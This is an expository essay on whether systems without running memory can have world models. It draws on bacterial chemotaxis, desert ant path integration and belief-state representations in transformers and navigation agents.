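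But this past need not belong to the system that has the model. A rover on its first day has no past on Mars, and a copy of a trained network has the same weights as the original without having been trained. The reply supports a claim about where models come from, which replaces the original claim that a system carrying nothing over from past inputs cannot represent the world.

There is also a practical reason to keep fixed structure and running memory apart. Suppose someone oils the door, and it now opens nine times in ten. A robot with running memory can notice that its pushes are succeeding more often and revise its estimate. A memoryless robot will go on choosing as if the probability were 0.7, however many times it pushes, until someone rebuilds or retrains it. (If the robot's weights keep changing while it acts, they are running memory by definition. A language model's weights usually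 stay fixed while its context grows, which makes it a mixed case.)

### Information that an outsider can recover

One can also object that the extracted model belongs to the observer. Suppose the robot at the door contains only a table that lists a first action for each k, with "horn" for 0 to 69 and "push" for 70 to 100. The number 0.7 appears nowhere in it. The observer calculates that number from the table, using knowledge of how the successes in 100 trials are distributed. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

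The information in the table does affect the robot's choices. If the table's choice changed at k = 50 instead of k = 70, the robot would choose badly for every k in between. This distinguishes the table from the trivial models that an observer can ascribe to a doorstop. But the table provides no way to apply its information to a new goal. An experimenter could test for this by changing one stored value about the door and checking which choices change. In a robot that plans with a stored probability, replacing 0.7 with 0.3 would alter its choices for every goal that involves the door, whereas changing one entry in the table would leave all the others the same.

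A table also becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. By Cifuentes's count, that number increases doubly exponentially with depth. Even with two states and two actions, there are more than 10⁷⁷ ways to write a goal of depth two, although many of them are equivalent. An agent that handles them all must work out its choices from something more compact than a table. This is a good reason to expect real general agents to have reusable models, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do, because its proof needs only about as many goals as there are trials.

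Reinforcement learning provides a real case in which an outsider can use the model in ways that the agent can't. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study "model-free" agents, which learn how much future reward to expect from each action in each state, without learning where the action leads. For each goal, these agents choose actions using only the current state. The value of an action is

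Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward, γ the discount factor and V the value of continuing from s′. Normally an agent learns Q from experience of the world. Letcher and colleagues take Q, r and the agent's policy as given and solve for P, the dynamics. If an action can lead only to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and its value is 0.7, then it leads to the first with probability 0.7.

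One goal is often not enough to work out where a move leads. If two squares in a maze are equally far from the goal, you can't tell from a move's value which of them it leads to. A second goal that is closer to one square than the other can distinguish them. When moves have random outcomes, in some worlds no single reward function is enough, even if the observer knows the values for every policy and discount factor. With as many suitably different goals as there are states, the equations generally have one solution.

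Letcher and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated arm with two joints, using four goals, each a target position for the fingertip. The agents' learned values were rough, but the dynamics extracted from them were very accurate. The researchers then trained new controllers entirely inside the extracted model. These controllers were close to optimal at making the joints turn at a set speed, although none of the original agents' goals involved speed.

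The original agents had no values for such goals, so they couldn't have used this information themselves. They choose actions by comparing stored values and never predict the next state. Some of the model may even come from the extraction method. The guarantees for continuous worlds with goals of this kind require infinitely many goals, and there were only four. Other dynamics might therefore fit the same values, and the network that Letcher and colleagues fitted may have been biased towards smooth, realistic ones.

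Suppose we count something as a model only if the system itself uses it to predict and plan. This excludes the robot's table and probably the agents with the simulated arm, but a system can still have a model without running memory. A chess program can receive the position afresh at each turn, use its built-in rules to search possible continuations, make its move and erase its working. (The input would have to include the few facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether a king has already moved.) The program stores intermediate results during each search, so it has running memory if we count time in processor cycles. But it uses a perfect dynamics model of chess to choose every move while keeping nothing from one turn to the next.

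## Is having a memory enough for having a model?

A system can have running memory with hardly any model, just as the chess program has a model but no running memory between turns. A burglar alarm that keeps ringing has running memory, but hardly a model of the house. The philosophical tests of representation suggest that the internal state should also carry information the senses don't currently supply, be capable of being wrong, and be usable for more than one purpose. A thermostat, a bacterium and an ant meet these conditions to very different degrees.

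### A thermostat with two thresholds

A thermostat with separate on and off temperatures has a little memory, which stops the furnace from constantly switching. Suppose the contact closes when the room cools to 19 degrees and opens when it warms to 21. Between these temperatures, the contact's position shows which one the room reached last. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and *Walking droplets, swimming microbes* (Libchaber and Tlusty, 2020) mentions it among the memory effects of non-living matter.

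This one bit adds information to the present reading. Suppose the room takes 10 minutes to warm by a degree and 30 minutes to cool by one. The heating is then on a quarter of the time at any temperature between the thresholds, so someone who knows only the temperature has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which threshold the room reached last. The state of the contact removes all of that uncertainty, so this thermostat scores 0.81 bits on the measure R, provided that the observer lists the last threshold among the facts about the environment.

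But the last threshold hardly matters to the room, except through the furnace. If someone closes the contact by hand while the room is cooling through 20 degrees, the contact is wrong about the past. The furnace then heats the room to 21 degrees and everything continues as before, without the temperature ever leaving the range the owner wanted. The bit has one use, which is to keep the furnace on or off until the next threshold, where the device overwrites it. (Real walls and radiators stay warm for a while after the heating stops, so the last threshold does help a little to predict the temperature. The thermostat makes no use of this.)

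### A bacterium that compares now with a moment ago

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It can't steer towards food, but if the concentration of an attractant, such as an amino acid, has been rising, it tends to swim longer before the next tumble. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer, and on average the bacterium drifts in that direction, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

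In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) used calculations to explain why such a small organism would struggle to compare the concentrations at its two ends. In a gradient that extends over about 20 millimetres, the two concentrations differ by only one part in 10,000. At a low concentration to which bacteria still respond, each end would have about 60 molecules of attractant near it, a number that fluctuates by about 13 per cent. Comparing over time is much easier. A bacterium that swims at 30 micrometres per second and remembers the concentration from a minute ago compares places about 2 millimetres apart, where the difference is one part in ten.

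To find out whether bacteria do this, Macnab and Koshland took *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli*, and changed the concentration of the amino acid serine around it in about 0.2 seconds. After the mixing, the concentration was the same everywhere, so a cell that compared its two ends would have swum normally. Instead, cells that had gone from no serine to 0.76 millimolar swam unusually smoothly. For some increases this lasted as long as five minutes. Cells that had gone from 1 millimolar to 0.24 tumbled repeatedly and recovered within 12 seconds. Cells at a steady concentration swam normally whether it was zero or 1 millimolar, so the other cells were responding to the concentration they had come from, not just the present one.

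Macnab and Koshland suggested that the attractant triggers a fast response and a slow one, and that the difference between them controls tumbling. In *E. coli*, the slow response is methylation. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme whose activity leads to tumbling. More attractant lowers this activity at once. Other enzymes then attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors until the activity returns to its usual level, which takes several seconds. If the attractant decreases, enzymes remove tags. The number of tags therefore lags behind the concentration. NWO-I's *Dynamics of a microbe's memory revealed by light* (2010) identifies these chemical changes as the bacterium's store of information about the past.

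*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (Segall, Block and Berg, 1986) measured how far back in time *E. coli* compares concentrations. Each cell was tethered to a surface by a single flagellum, so the flagellum's motor turned the cell instead. The cells gave the concentration over the past second a positive weight and the concentration over the previous three seconds a negative weight, and responded to the difference. Mutants that could neither add nor remove methyl groups weighted the past second much as usual but did not compare it with the earlier three. After a slight rise in concentration, these mutants still had not adapted after up to 12 seconds.

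Libchaber and Tlusty give a formula for the weight of the concentration t seconds ago,

w(t) = (1/τ) e^(−t/τ) [t/τ − ½(t/τ)²],

where τ is roughly one second. The weight is positive for times up to 2τ ago and negative for earlier ones. The cell's response is the sum of all past concentrations, each multiplied by its weight. Because the positive and negative weights cancel exactly, a steady concentration produces no response, however high it is. If the concentration rises by k every second, the sum is kτ. The response therefore depends on how fast the concentration is changing and not on its level.

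A bacterium that could sense the current rate of change directly would need no memory for this task. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) show in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* that the best response in their model of a swimming cell depends only on that rate. They add that real bacteria can't respond in this ideal way, because they have to infer the rate from molecules that arrive over some period. *E. coli* therefore uses memory because it has no sensor for the rate itself. According to *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*, some bacteria that crawl on surfaces do without comparing concentrations over time, because they can compare them along their own bodies.

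Mattingly and colleagues estimate that *E. coli* gains only about 0.01 bits of information per second in this way, in gradients that extend over millimetres to centimetres. Runs last about a second, and a cell would need 1 bit per run to know whether it was heading up or down the gradient. Someone with 0.01 bits of information about which of two equally likely directions is correct would guess right about 56 per cent of the time. Yet the cells climb at about 66 per cent of the highest speed that this much information allows.

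Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues later found, in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), that in shallow gradients the cells capture only about 1 per cent of the relevant information in the molecules that reach them. Noise in the cell's own signalling causes most of the loss. Endres, in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), comments that the cells may not need more information. In simulations, an ideal cell that used all of it climbed the gradient only a few times faster.

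The bacterium's state carries information that its receptors can't currently detect, such as the concentration three seconds ago. This state can also mislead the cell. In Macnab and Koshland's apparatus, bacteria swam smoothly as though they were climbing a gradient, although no direction was better than any other. Their memory was accurate, because the concentration had risen. The mistake came from the cell's fixed structure, which works only if concentrations change mainly because the cell has moved.

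But as far as these experiments show, the comparison only hastens or delays the next tumble. The bacterium can't use it to return to a richer spot it passed a minute ago. *E. coli* has many other kinds of memory. Libchaber and Tlusty list some that last milliseconds and others, such as its genetic record of viruses, that last generations. These serve other purposes, so they don't make the comparison more versatile.

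### An ant that keeps track of home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for dead insects on the salt pans of North Africa, sometimes more than 100 metres from its nest. It wanders on the way out, but once it has found food it runs straight back, using path integration, or dead reckoning. The ant gets its direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and estimates distance mainly from its strides.

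Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual Navigation in Insects*, emphasise that the ant doesn't store its path and work out the way home at the end. It keeps a running total. Let r be its distance from the nest and φ its direction as seen from there. If the ant walks a short distance s, at an angle δ to the line leading straight away from the nest, the totals change by

Δr = s cos δ and Δφ = (s sin δ)/r.

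For example, an ant 10 metres from the nest that walks 10 centimetres sideways remains 10 metres away, but its direction changes by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. The new total depends only on the old one and the latest movement, so the ant can forget the rest of its route. (Real ants seem to use an approximation. After an outward path with one sharp turn, they head home slightly in the wrong direction, which takes them closer to the first leg of their route and may help them find familiar landmarks.)

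Experimenters test whether this total guides the ant by moving the ant. Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, trained ants to find food at the end of a 15-metre channel, then caught them there and released them on a featureless test ground. The ants ran parallel to the channel, as if they had not been moved. They went 11.1 metres on average before searching for the nest; runs home from a straight channel usually fall somewhat short. Wehner and colleagues report that ants caught after returning to the nest, then released on ground without landmarks, start searching where they are put down, with no preference for their previous direction home. Both groups sense much the same things, so the difference must come from running memory.

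Narendra, Cheng and Wehner (2007), in *Acquiring, retaining and integrating memories of the outbound distance*, tested whether ants that repeat a journey for days run a certain distance out of habit. They trained ants of an Australian species on five trips of 6 or 12 metres, then doubled or halved the distance on the sixth. Ants released immediately ran the distance of the sixth trip, whatever they had done before, which ruled out habit. After a 24-hour delay, ants no longer relied on that distance.

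In another experiment, researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres to a feeder, caught them there, and either glued pig-bristle stilts to their legs or cut their legs short. They then released the ants in a long channel and noted where the ants searched for the nest. Later they tested the same ants again, after the ants had walked to the feeder on their altered legs.

| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward trip |
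|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut halfway up the shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The ants with stilts ran too far because each stride covered more ground than it had on the way out. When they made both trips on stilts, the error disappeared. The ant's total therefore seems to work as a stride count, which gives the right distance to the nest only if the strides out and back are equally long.

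The displacement and stilts experiments both show that an ant acts on its total even when the total is wrong. Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, even made homing ants run away from home. They had each ant repeat a familiar route from the feeder to the nest several times after it had already reached the nest. Landmarks guided the ant correctly, but it kept adding the extra trips to its total, which ended up pointing the wrong way.

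Unlike the bacterium, the ant uses its total for several things. Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden, in *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant*, found that homing ants follow the smell of a nest only when the total indicates that they are close to home. This helps because they pass other colonies on the way and can't tell those nests from their own by smell. The distance travelled also affects how ants allow for error. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that distance influences how they search for the nest. Ants on their way to a known feeder aim downwind of it so that they can follow its smell upwind, and how far they follow it depends on the length of the trip. A simple rule relating distance to likely error could produce these behaviours, so they don't show that the ant stores its uncertainty separately,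 as a belief state would.

Ants can also use path integration to return to food. Collett and colleagues trained ants to walk along a channel to a feeder, then shortened the channel and turned it by 38 degrees. When the ants came out, they immediately changed direction and headed roughly towards the feeder's usual position. To do this, an ant has to compare its current position, X, with a stored position for the feeder, G. The vector it should follow is

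G − X.

If the feeder is 12 metres east of the nest, and the ant is 9 metres east and 4 metres north of the nest, the ant should go 3 metres east and 4 metres south.

The ant therefore has a state estimate that passes every test the thermostat and the bacterium fail, but this doesn't mean it has a map. Wehner and colleagues argue that vectors, remembered views and familiar routes are enough to explain what ants and bees do. They also describe a shortcut in the insects' compass. The pattern of polarised light in the sky changes as the sun rises, but the insects match it against a single built-in template. The insects make systematic errors if they learn a direction under the whole sky and then see only a small patch of it.

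### Rosen's anticipatory systems

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that organisms differ from other physical systems in how they deal with the future. He called a system anticipatory if it contains a model of itself and its environment and uses the model to guide its behaviour. In *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) argues that in organisms this model is the memory. Unlike a metal plate, which gets no use from a dent, organisms use the traces that past events leave in them, and this helps them because conditions tend to recur.

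If that is right, memory is enough for a model as long as the system uses it. But the thermostat also uses its bit, and nobody needs to suppose it anticipates anything. Dodig-Crnkovic counts chemotaxis as anticipation because the bacterium acts on the trend it expects. However, the bacterium stores only past concentrations, and the expectation that the trend will continue is built into its fixed structure.

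The daily clock of cyanobacteria, another of Dodig-Crnkovic's examples, is a better case. A protein called KaiC gains and loses phosphate groups in a cycle that lasts about a day. Light and darkness set the clock, but it keeps running without them, so its state can prepare the cell for dawn while it is still dark. If the hours of light changed, the clock would be wrong until it adjusted. But a record of when it was last light would not be enough to predict dawn. The prediction also depends on how fast the cycle runs, which is part of the cell's fixed structure rather than its memory and amounts to a very simple dynamics model.

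### A store that can be written and read

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue that flexible behaviour requires a memory that the nervous system can write values to and later read, as a computer does, and not just a state that outlasts its cause. An animal can't know in advance which facts it will have to combine. If it stores the positions of ten places, it can work out any of the 90 journeys from one to another by subtraction, whereas if experience only changed its reactions, it would have to acquire a separate reaction for each journey. Gallistel and King reject the idea that learning consists only of rewiring, because a changed reaction isn't a value that other calculations can use.

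Other researchers reply that a network can do this through changes in its dynamics. Rocha and Hordijk (2005) describe this position in *Material Representations*, though they don't fully share it. A network of simple units can respond appropriately to different situations by settling into different stable patterns of activity. What it has learned is spread over all its connections, and no separate symbol holds a memory for another part to look up.

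This reply works well for the bacterium, whose methyl groups act directly on the receptors that carry them. It may also work for the ant's running total. Wehner and colleagues mention a neural architecture, outlined by Georg Hartmann and Wehner in 1995, that could carry out path integration. In a network of this general kind, the pattern of activity can itself be the total, and each stride can shift it slightly.

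The feeder's position is harder to explain in this way. G has to stay the same while X changes with every stride. It also has to outlast the ant's return to the nest, where X goes back to zero, according to Knaden and Wehner's *Ant navigation* (2005). A network could hold G in a lasting change to its connections, but that change would then function as a store, because it would preserve a value for a later comparison. Rocha and Hordijk themselves think that representations need some kind of inert structure. Their example is DNA, which matters to a cell for the information it holds rather than for its chemical activity.

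An experiment by Collett and colleagues suggests that ants use one stored value for two different journeys. The ants walked to a feeder along one channel, and the researchers then carried them to the start of another, which led back to the nest from a different direction. After several days, the researchers let ants run in the open. Ants leaving the feeder headed in a direction between those of the two channels, at 267 degrees on average. Ants leaving the nest for the feeder headed at 93 degrees, almost exactly the opposite way. Collett and colleagues propose that the ant stores its total at the feeder and uses it as the goal in both directions, reversing its compass in between. Averaging the outward and return trips to locate the food would explain the journeys to the feeder but not the change in the journeys home. A network without a separate store could also produce both headings, but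 only if both journeys depended on the same change in its connections.

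## What do trained neural networks keep of their past?

Experimenters had to infer what the ants stored by observing where they ran, but researchers can record or change every number inside an artificial neural network. Training usually rewards a network only for predicting or acting well, so what it keeps is evidence about whether learning those tasks leads a network to compress its past.

### Fixed-size state and stored context

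A recurrent network takes its input one step at a time and carries forward an internal state of fixed size. If that state is 1,000 numbers, they have to hold everything the network keeps, whether it has taken ten steps or ten thousand. The network can't recover information it has discarded, even if that information is needed at a later step.

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back instead. Its attention layers compare each position in its context, the stretch of tokens (words or pieces of words) available to it, with earlier positions and draw information from those that seem most relevant. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this removes any inherent pressure to compress the past. To predict the even process, a recurrent network has to track whether the current run of 1s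 is odd or even in length, while a transformer could count back to the last 0 every time.

If we count the context as input, a transformer is strictly memoryless. Its weights normally stay fixed while it runs, and the same context gives the same probabilities for the next token. Programs store intermediate results for earlier tokens, but only to save time, since the network could recompute them. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) looks at the same arrangement from outside and says that the model is not a memoryless process, because a chat program sends it the whole conversation with every new message and then adds the reply to the record.

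A transformer can be correctly described either as memoryless or as having a memory, because its history is stored in its input. The proof that a memoryless state adds nothing to its input therefore rules out very little here. We don't yet know whether the transformer turns that history into an estimate of the world's present state.

Waites puts the limit on the record's length at 200,000 tokens for most models and perhaps a million for some. An academic paper takes about 10,000. As the context fills up, a separate program often has a language model summarise it, then replaces it with the summary. The whole system then works like a recurrent network, since each new summary depends on the last one and on what has happened since. Like a recurrent network, it can lose early information that matters later. Waites imagines someone who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for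 four hours. The summaries keep the sport but drop the gambling problem, so when the user asks for betting tips, the chatbot no longer has the information that should change its answer.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to navigate simulated copies of real houses without sight. At each step, the agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to where it had started. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It had no sensor for walls, and no part of the network was designed to make maps. Unlike the ant, the agent didn't have to work out its own position, but it did have to remember what was in the way.

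In houses it had never been in, the agent reached its goal 95.1 per cent of the time and scored 62.9 per cent for path efficiency. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46 per cent for efficiency, even with an oracle choosing which way to turn at each wall.

When the researchers cut the network's memory to the latest reading, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they let it use more steps, up to about 1,000. They cut the memory of an agent that had learned to rely on it, so this doesn't show how well the best memoryless agent could do. But a memoryless agent would struggle with walls. If it walks straight into one and stays where it is, its reading doesn't change, so it can't detect that it has been blocked. The trained network's memory did hold information about collisions. Using just ten of the 3,072 numbers in that memory, a simple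 classifier could determine with 96 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused one.

To find out what else the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues transplanted it. One agent travelled from a starting point to its goal. A second agent, trained to use such memories, then began at the same starting point with the first agent's final memory. It scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency and cut out detours that the first agent had made. A second agent with an empty memory scored about 72 per cent, so the transplant accounted for only about 13 of the 22 points gained over the first agent. Memories from an untrained network that was led along the same path were no better than empty ones. The transplanted memory worked equally well for the journey back, whereas a list of moves to repeat would not have.

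The researchers also trained a separate network, a decoder, to use the memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. On a measure of overlap with the real plan, where 100 per cent is a perfect match, the drawings averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained network. Some of the plan came from what the decoder had learned about houses. If the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second one parallel to it, as in a corridor.

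How much of a map researchers find depends partly on the method they use to look for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one decoder correctly identified 75.7 per cent of the cells in an 11-by-11 grid from a language model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. A decoder that could only add up weighted activations correctly identified 39.1 per cent.

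The blind agents' memories were selective. Positions from detours were harder to recover than positions from the rest of the route, which fits the theorems that require an agent to remember only what its tasks depend on. What an agent remembered also depended on what varied during training. When Wijmans and colleagues trained one in a single house with fixed coordinates, it stored the map in its weights. It learned the shortest paths and succeeded every time in that house, but never in a new one.

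They found no convincing evidence of such maps in the memories of agents that could see. They suggest that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. For an agent that can see, the easier solution may be to keep looking, as Brooks's robots did.

Later results are mixed. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) studied a recurrent agent that found nearly optimal paths through unfamiliar mazes. Disturbing the parts of its state most closely linked to its movements made it navigate much worse, so the agent used those parts, although the disturbance could have damaged other things besides a map. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied memory and planning in simulated foragers and reported that its agents "do not yet use structured maps".

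### Beliefs inside a transformer

A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must distinguish between histories that lead to different futures. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer does too. They trained small transformers on symbols from sources with a few hidden states. Because they knew how each source worked, they could calculate the correct belief state after any sequence.

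One source had three hidden states, so a belief about which state it is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The correct beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted weighted sums of the network's 64 activations to these beliefs, and the results reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the weights to a fifth of the sequences and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting method had not created it.

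A second source repeatedly produces two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but it does help to predict the third. The network's activations differed depending on such information, even when it didn't affect the prediction of the next bit. Distances between activations closely matched distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. They matched distances between predictions of the next symbol much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The researchers found this structure only when they combined activations from all the network's layers.

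A transformer could have looked back at the first bit only when it needed to. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that performs this task perfectly without beliefs that can be read off in this simple way. So the appearance of beliefs in this form is a finding about training, not a logical necessity. The study didn't test whether the networks used these beliefs.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer with a single layer produces such beliefs. Exact updating goes one step at a time, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. If s is a possible hidden state now and zₖ is the token at position k, the attention part of the network computes roughly

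P(s) + Σₖ [P(s | zₖ) − P(s)].

One part of the network starts from the belief one would hold without any evidence and adds a correction for each token, calculated independently of the others. Older tokens count for less, because the source may have changed state since. In one network, the weight fell by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, so a token five steps further back had about 5 per cent of the weight. The result only approximates the correct belief, but the next part of the network brings it very close.

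This transformer recomputes its belief from the stored tokens at every position instead of carrying it forward. It therefore has both a compressed estimate of the present and, in its context, the uncompressed past.

A network may not need to represent a belief state in full. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent sources whose outputs were merged into single tokens. A joint belief about all five sources takes 242 dimensions to represent, while five separate beliefs take only ten in total. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations. When the sources were not quite independent, the networks still started with separate beliefs, even though this made their predictions worse, and added dimensions only later.

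Real text has no known list of hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable biased its choice of words. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring. At each token it stayed where it was with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring state. A small transformer was trained on the text without being given the variable. A decoder could identify the current state from the transformer's activations 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer given full details of the writer and the ring, and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

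Most of this accuracy came from recognising a state by the words that are more likely in it. Learning how the variable moved added a little, mainly just after a change. A second transformer was trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other state, and its activations still revealed the state about 52 per cent of the time on the original text.

Evidence from a full-sized language model is weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might together encode a belief. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the features combined predicted the model's output better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also scored high when Levinson used it to steer the model's writing. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Its score was 0.42, not far above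 the 0.36 of the best randomly assembled group, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

### Having the history without knowing the present

A network that compresses its past well should also treat histories the same way if they lead to the same future. Teoh and colleagues tested this on transformers trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. An ordinary transformer always chose a legal turn in the standard test. But when two routes led to the same junction, with the same destination ahead, it continued the same way only 65 per cent of the time. When random detours replaced most of its chosen turns, it completed 85 per cent of its journeys legally.

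Teoh and colleagues then added a second training task, which required the network's internal state and the next token to be enough to predict its next internal state. A recurrent network meets this requirement automatically. They prove that if a transformer also meets it, and predicts each next token perfectly, its state is sufficient for predicting the whole future. In practice, the share of matching continuations rose to 71 per cent and success with detours rose to 95 per cent. The network's states also shrank from the equivalent of 160 dimensions to about 53.

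*Belief-State Engine* (2026) similarly criticises language models that plan from a full history, because their behaviour can depend on the order or wording of the record even when those differences are irrelevant to what is true now.

Potapov's maze of unseen walls shows how this can hurt performance. The player knows the rules, the size of the grid and its starting position, and has to find a key, a treasure chest and the exit. Potapov gave language models every previous action and observation at each step. In the easiest three-by-three mazes, the best of four lightweight models succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for random moves. In five-by-four mazes with rivers and pits that moved the player, none of the four did better than random moves, which succeeded about 3 per cent of the time. In a few runs with stronger models, GPT-5.5 solved about 30 per cent of these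 mazes and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40 per cent.

Potapov then had the models write themselves a note before each move about what they had explored and what they planned. GPT-5.5 rose to 60 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 70. Everything in the notes about the maze followed from the history the models already had, so Potapov concludes from the improvement that they had not worked out this information internally. That is plausible, but the notes also contained plans and gave the models more steps of computation, and nobody checked their activations for a map. Newer models may need less help, but these models did much better with a rough state estimate added to the complete record of the past than with the record alone.

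It also matters how such notes treat uncertainty. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent that can't reach an online service a few times and records that the service has failed. It then stops trying, so it never finds out that the service was only busy. Their own system keeps both explanations, each with a probability. If an explanation has probability p and new evidence supports it with strength d, the probability becomes

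1 − (1 − p)(1 − d),

so evidence of strength 0.4 raises 0.5 to 0.7. These figures needn't add up to 1 across rival explanations, so they are only a rough belief state. Even so, the system had the best average results on a test of long conversations and a test of acting in a simulated environment.

### Three kinds of memory for a video model

Some networks learn a dynamics model directly, by predicting the next frame of a video from recent frames and actions. Laird and Clark (2025), in *On Memory*, compared ways of adding memory to such a network. Their transformer took in only nine frames at a time. They hoped that memory would let it generate video of leaving a room and returning to find it unchanged, but they ran a simpler test. The network first processed a stretch of video from a two-room maze. It was then given the nine frames before that stretch and had to reproduce the stretch with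 only its memory to help.

They tried three stores and five ways of feeding each one into the network. The table gives the results for the best way of feeding in each store, over ten imagined frames. Similarity compares the imagined pictures with the real ones and is 1 when they are identical. The error is measured on the network's internal code for each frame.

| Added memory | What it keeps | Similarity | Error |
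|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Cache | Earlier frames in coded form | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| State-space model | A recurrent state of fixed size | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| Titans | Weights that change as the network runs | 0.71 | 1.19 |

The cache did best because it contained the frames the network had to reproduce. The task tested recall, so a good score doesn't show that the network had a model of the maze. A cache also grows with every frame, whereas the recurrent state stays the same size, and it still improved the pictures. Over 20 frames, the network without added memory began to generate walls and objects that weren't there. With the cache, it got the layout right but the colour of the walls wrong.

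A memory store helps only if the network can use it. Eight of the 15 combinations produced less accurate pictures, by this measure of similarity, than the network with no added memory. Two of those eight used the cache.

### Storing only what the model cannot predict

If an agent already has a good dynamics model, it needn't store what the model could fill in. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemoWM*, built a memory on this principle for agents that use websites. The system turns each observation into a list of coded values and has a dynamics model predict every value from the previous observations and actions. It stores the real value only if

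(chance of a wrong prediction) × (effect of an error on later answers) ≥ λ × (bits needed to store it),

where λ sets the price of storage. When the agent later needs the observation, the same model fills in the gaps.

On five tests of long-term memory, the system answered an average of 42.4 per cent of questions correctly, 2.6 percentage points more than the best of twelve other systems. It used less than half as much storage as any of them. Most of the compression came from the compact code. On one test, the code alone reduced storage from 262,500 bits per observation to 6,200, and the dynamics model reduced it further to 4,300, with little change in accuracy.

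The rule includes the effect of an error because surprising things are often unimportant. An unpredictable advertisement may never matter, while a setting that hasn't changed for weeks may determine what the agent should do. Zeng and colleagues compared rules at the same level of damage to the answers. A rule based only on unpredictability needed 42 per cent more storage than theirs, while choosing values at random needed 33 per cent more.

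The dynamics model takes up space too, but the agent stores it only once. If it has P parameters of 16 bits each and the agent remembers N steps, the total storage per step is

16P/N + R(P),

where R(P) is the number of bits the agent still has to store for each step. A larger model makes better predictions and so reduces R, but its own cost is worthwhile only if the agent remembers enough steps to share it. A model with 5 million parameters adds 8,000 bits per step for an agent that remembers 10,000 steps, and only 80 for one that remembers a million. Zeng and colleagues found that the cheapest size rose from about half a million parameters at 10,000 steps towards 29 million for much longer records. An agent that has more to remember should therefore put more of what it knows into fixed structure, and use its running memory for the events that even a good model could not have told it about.
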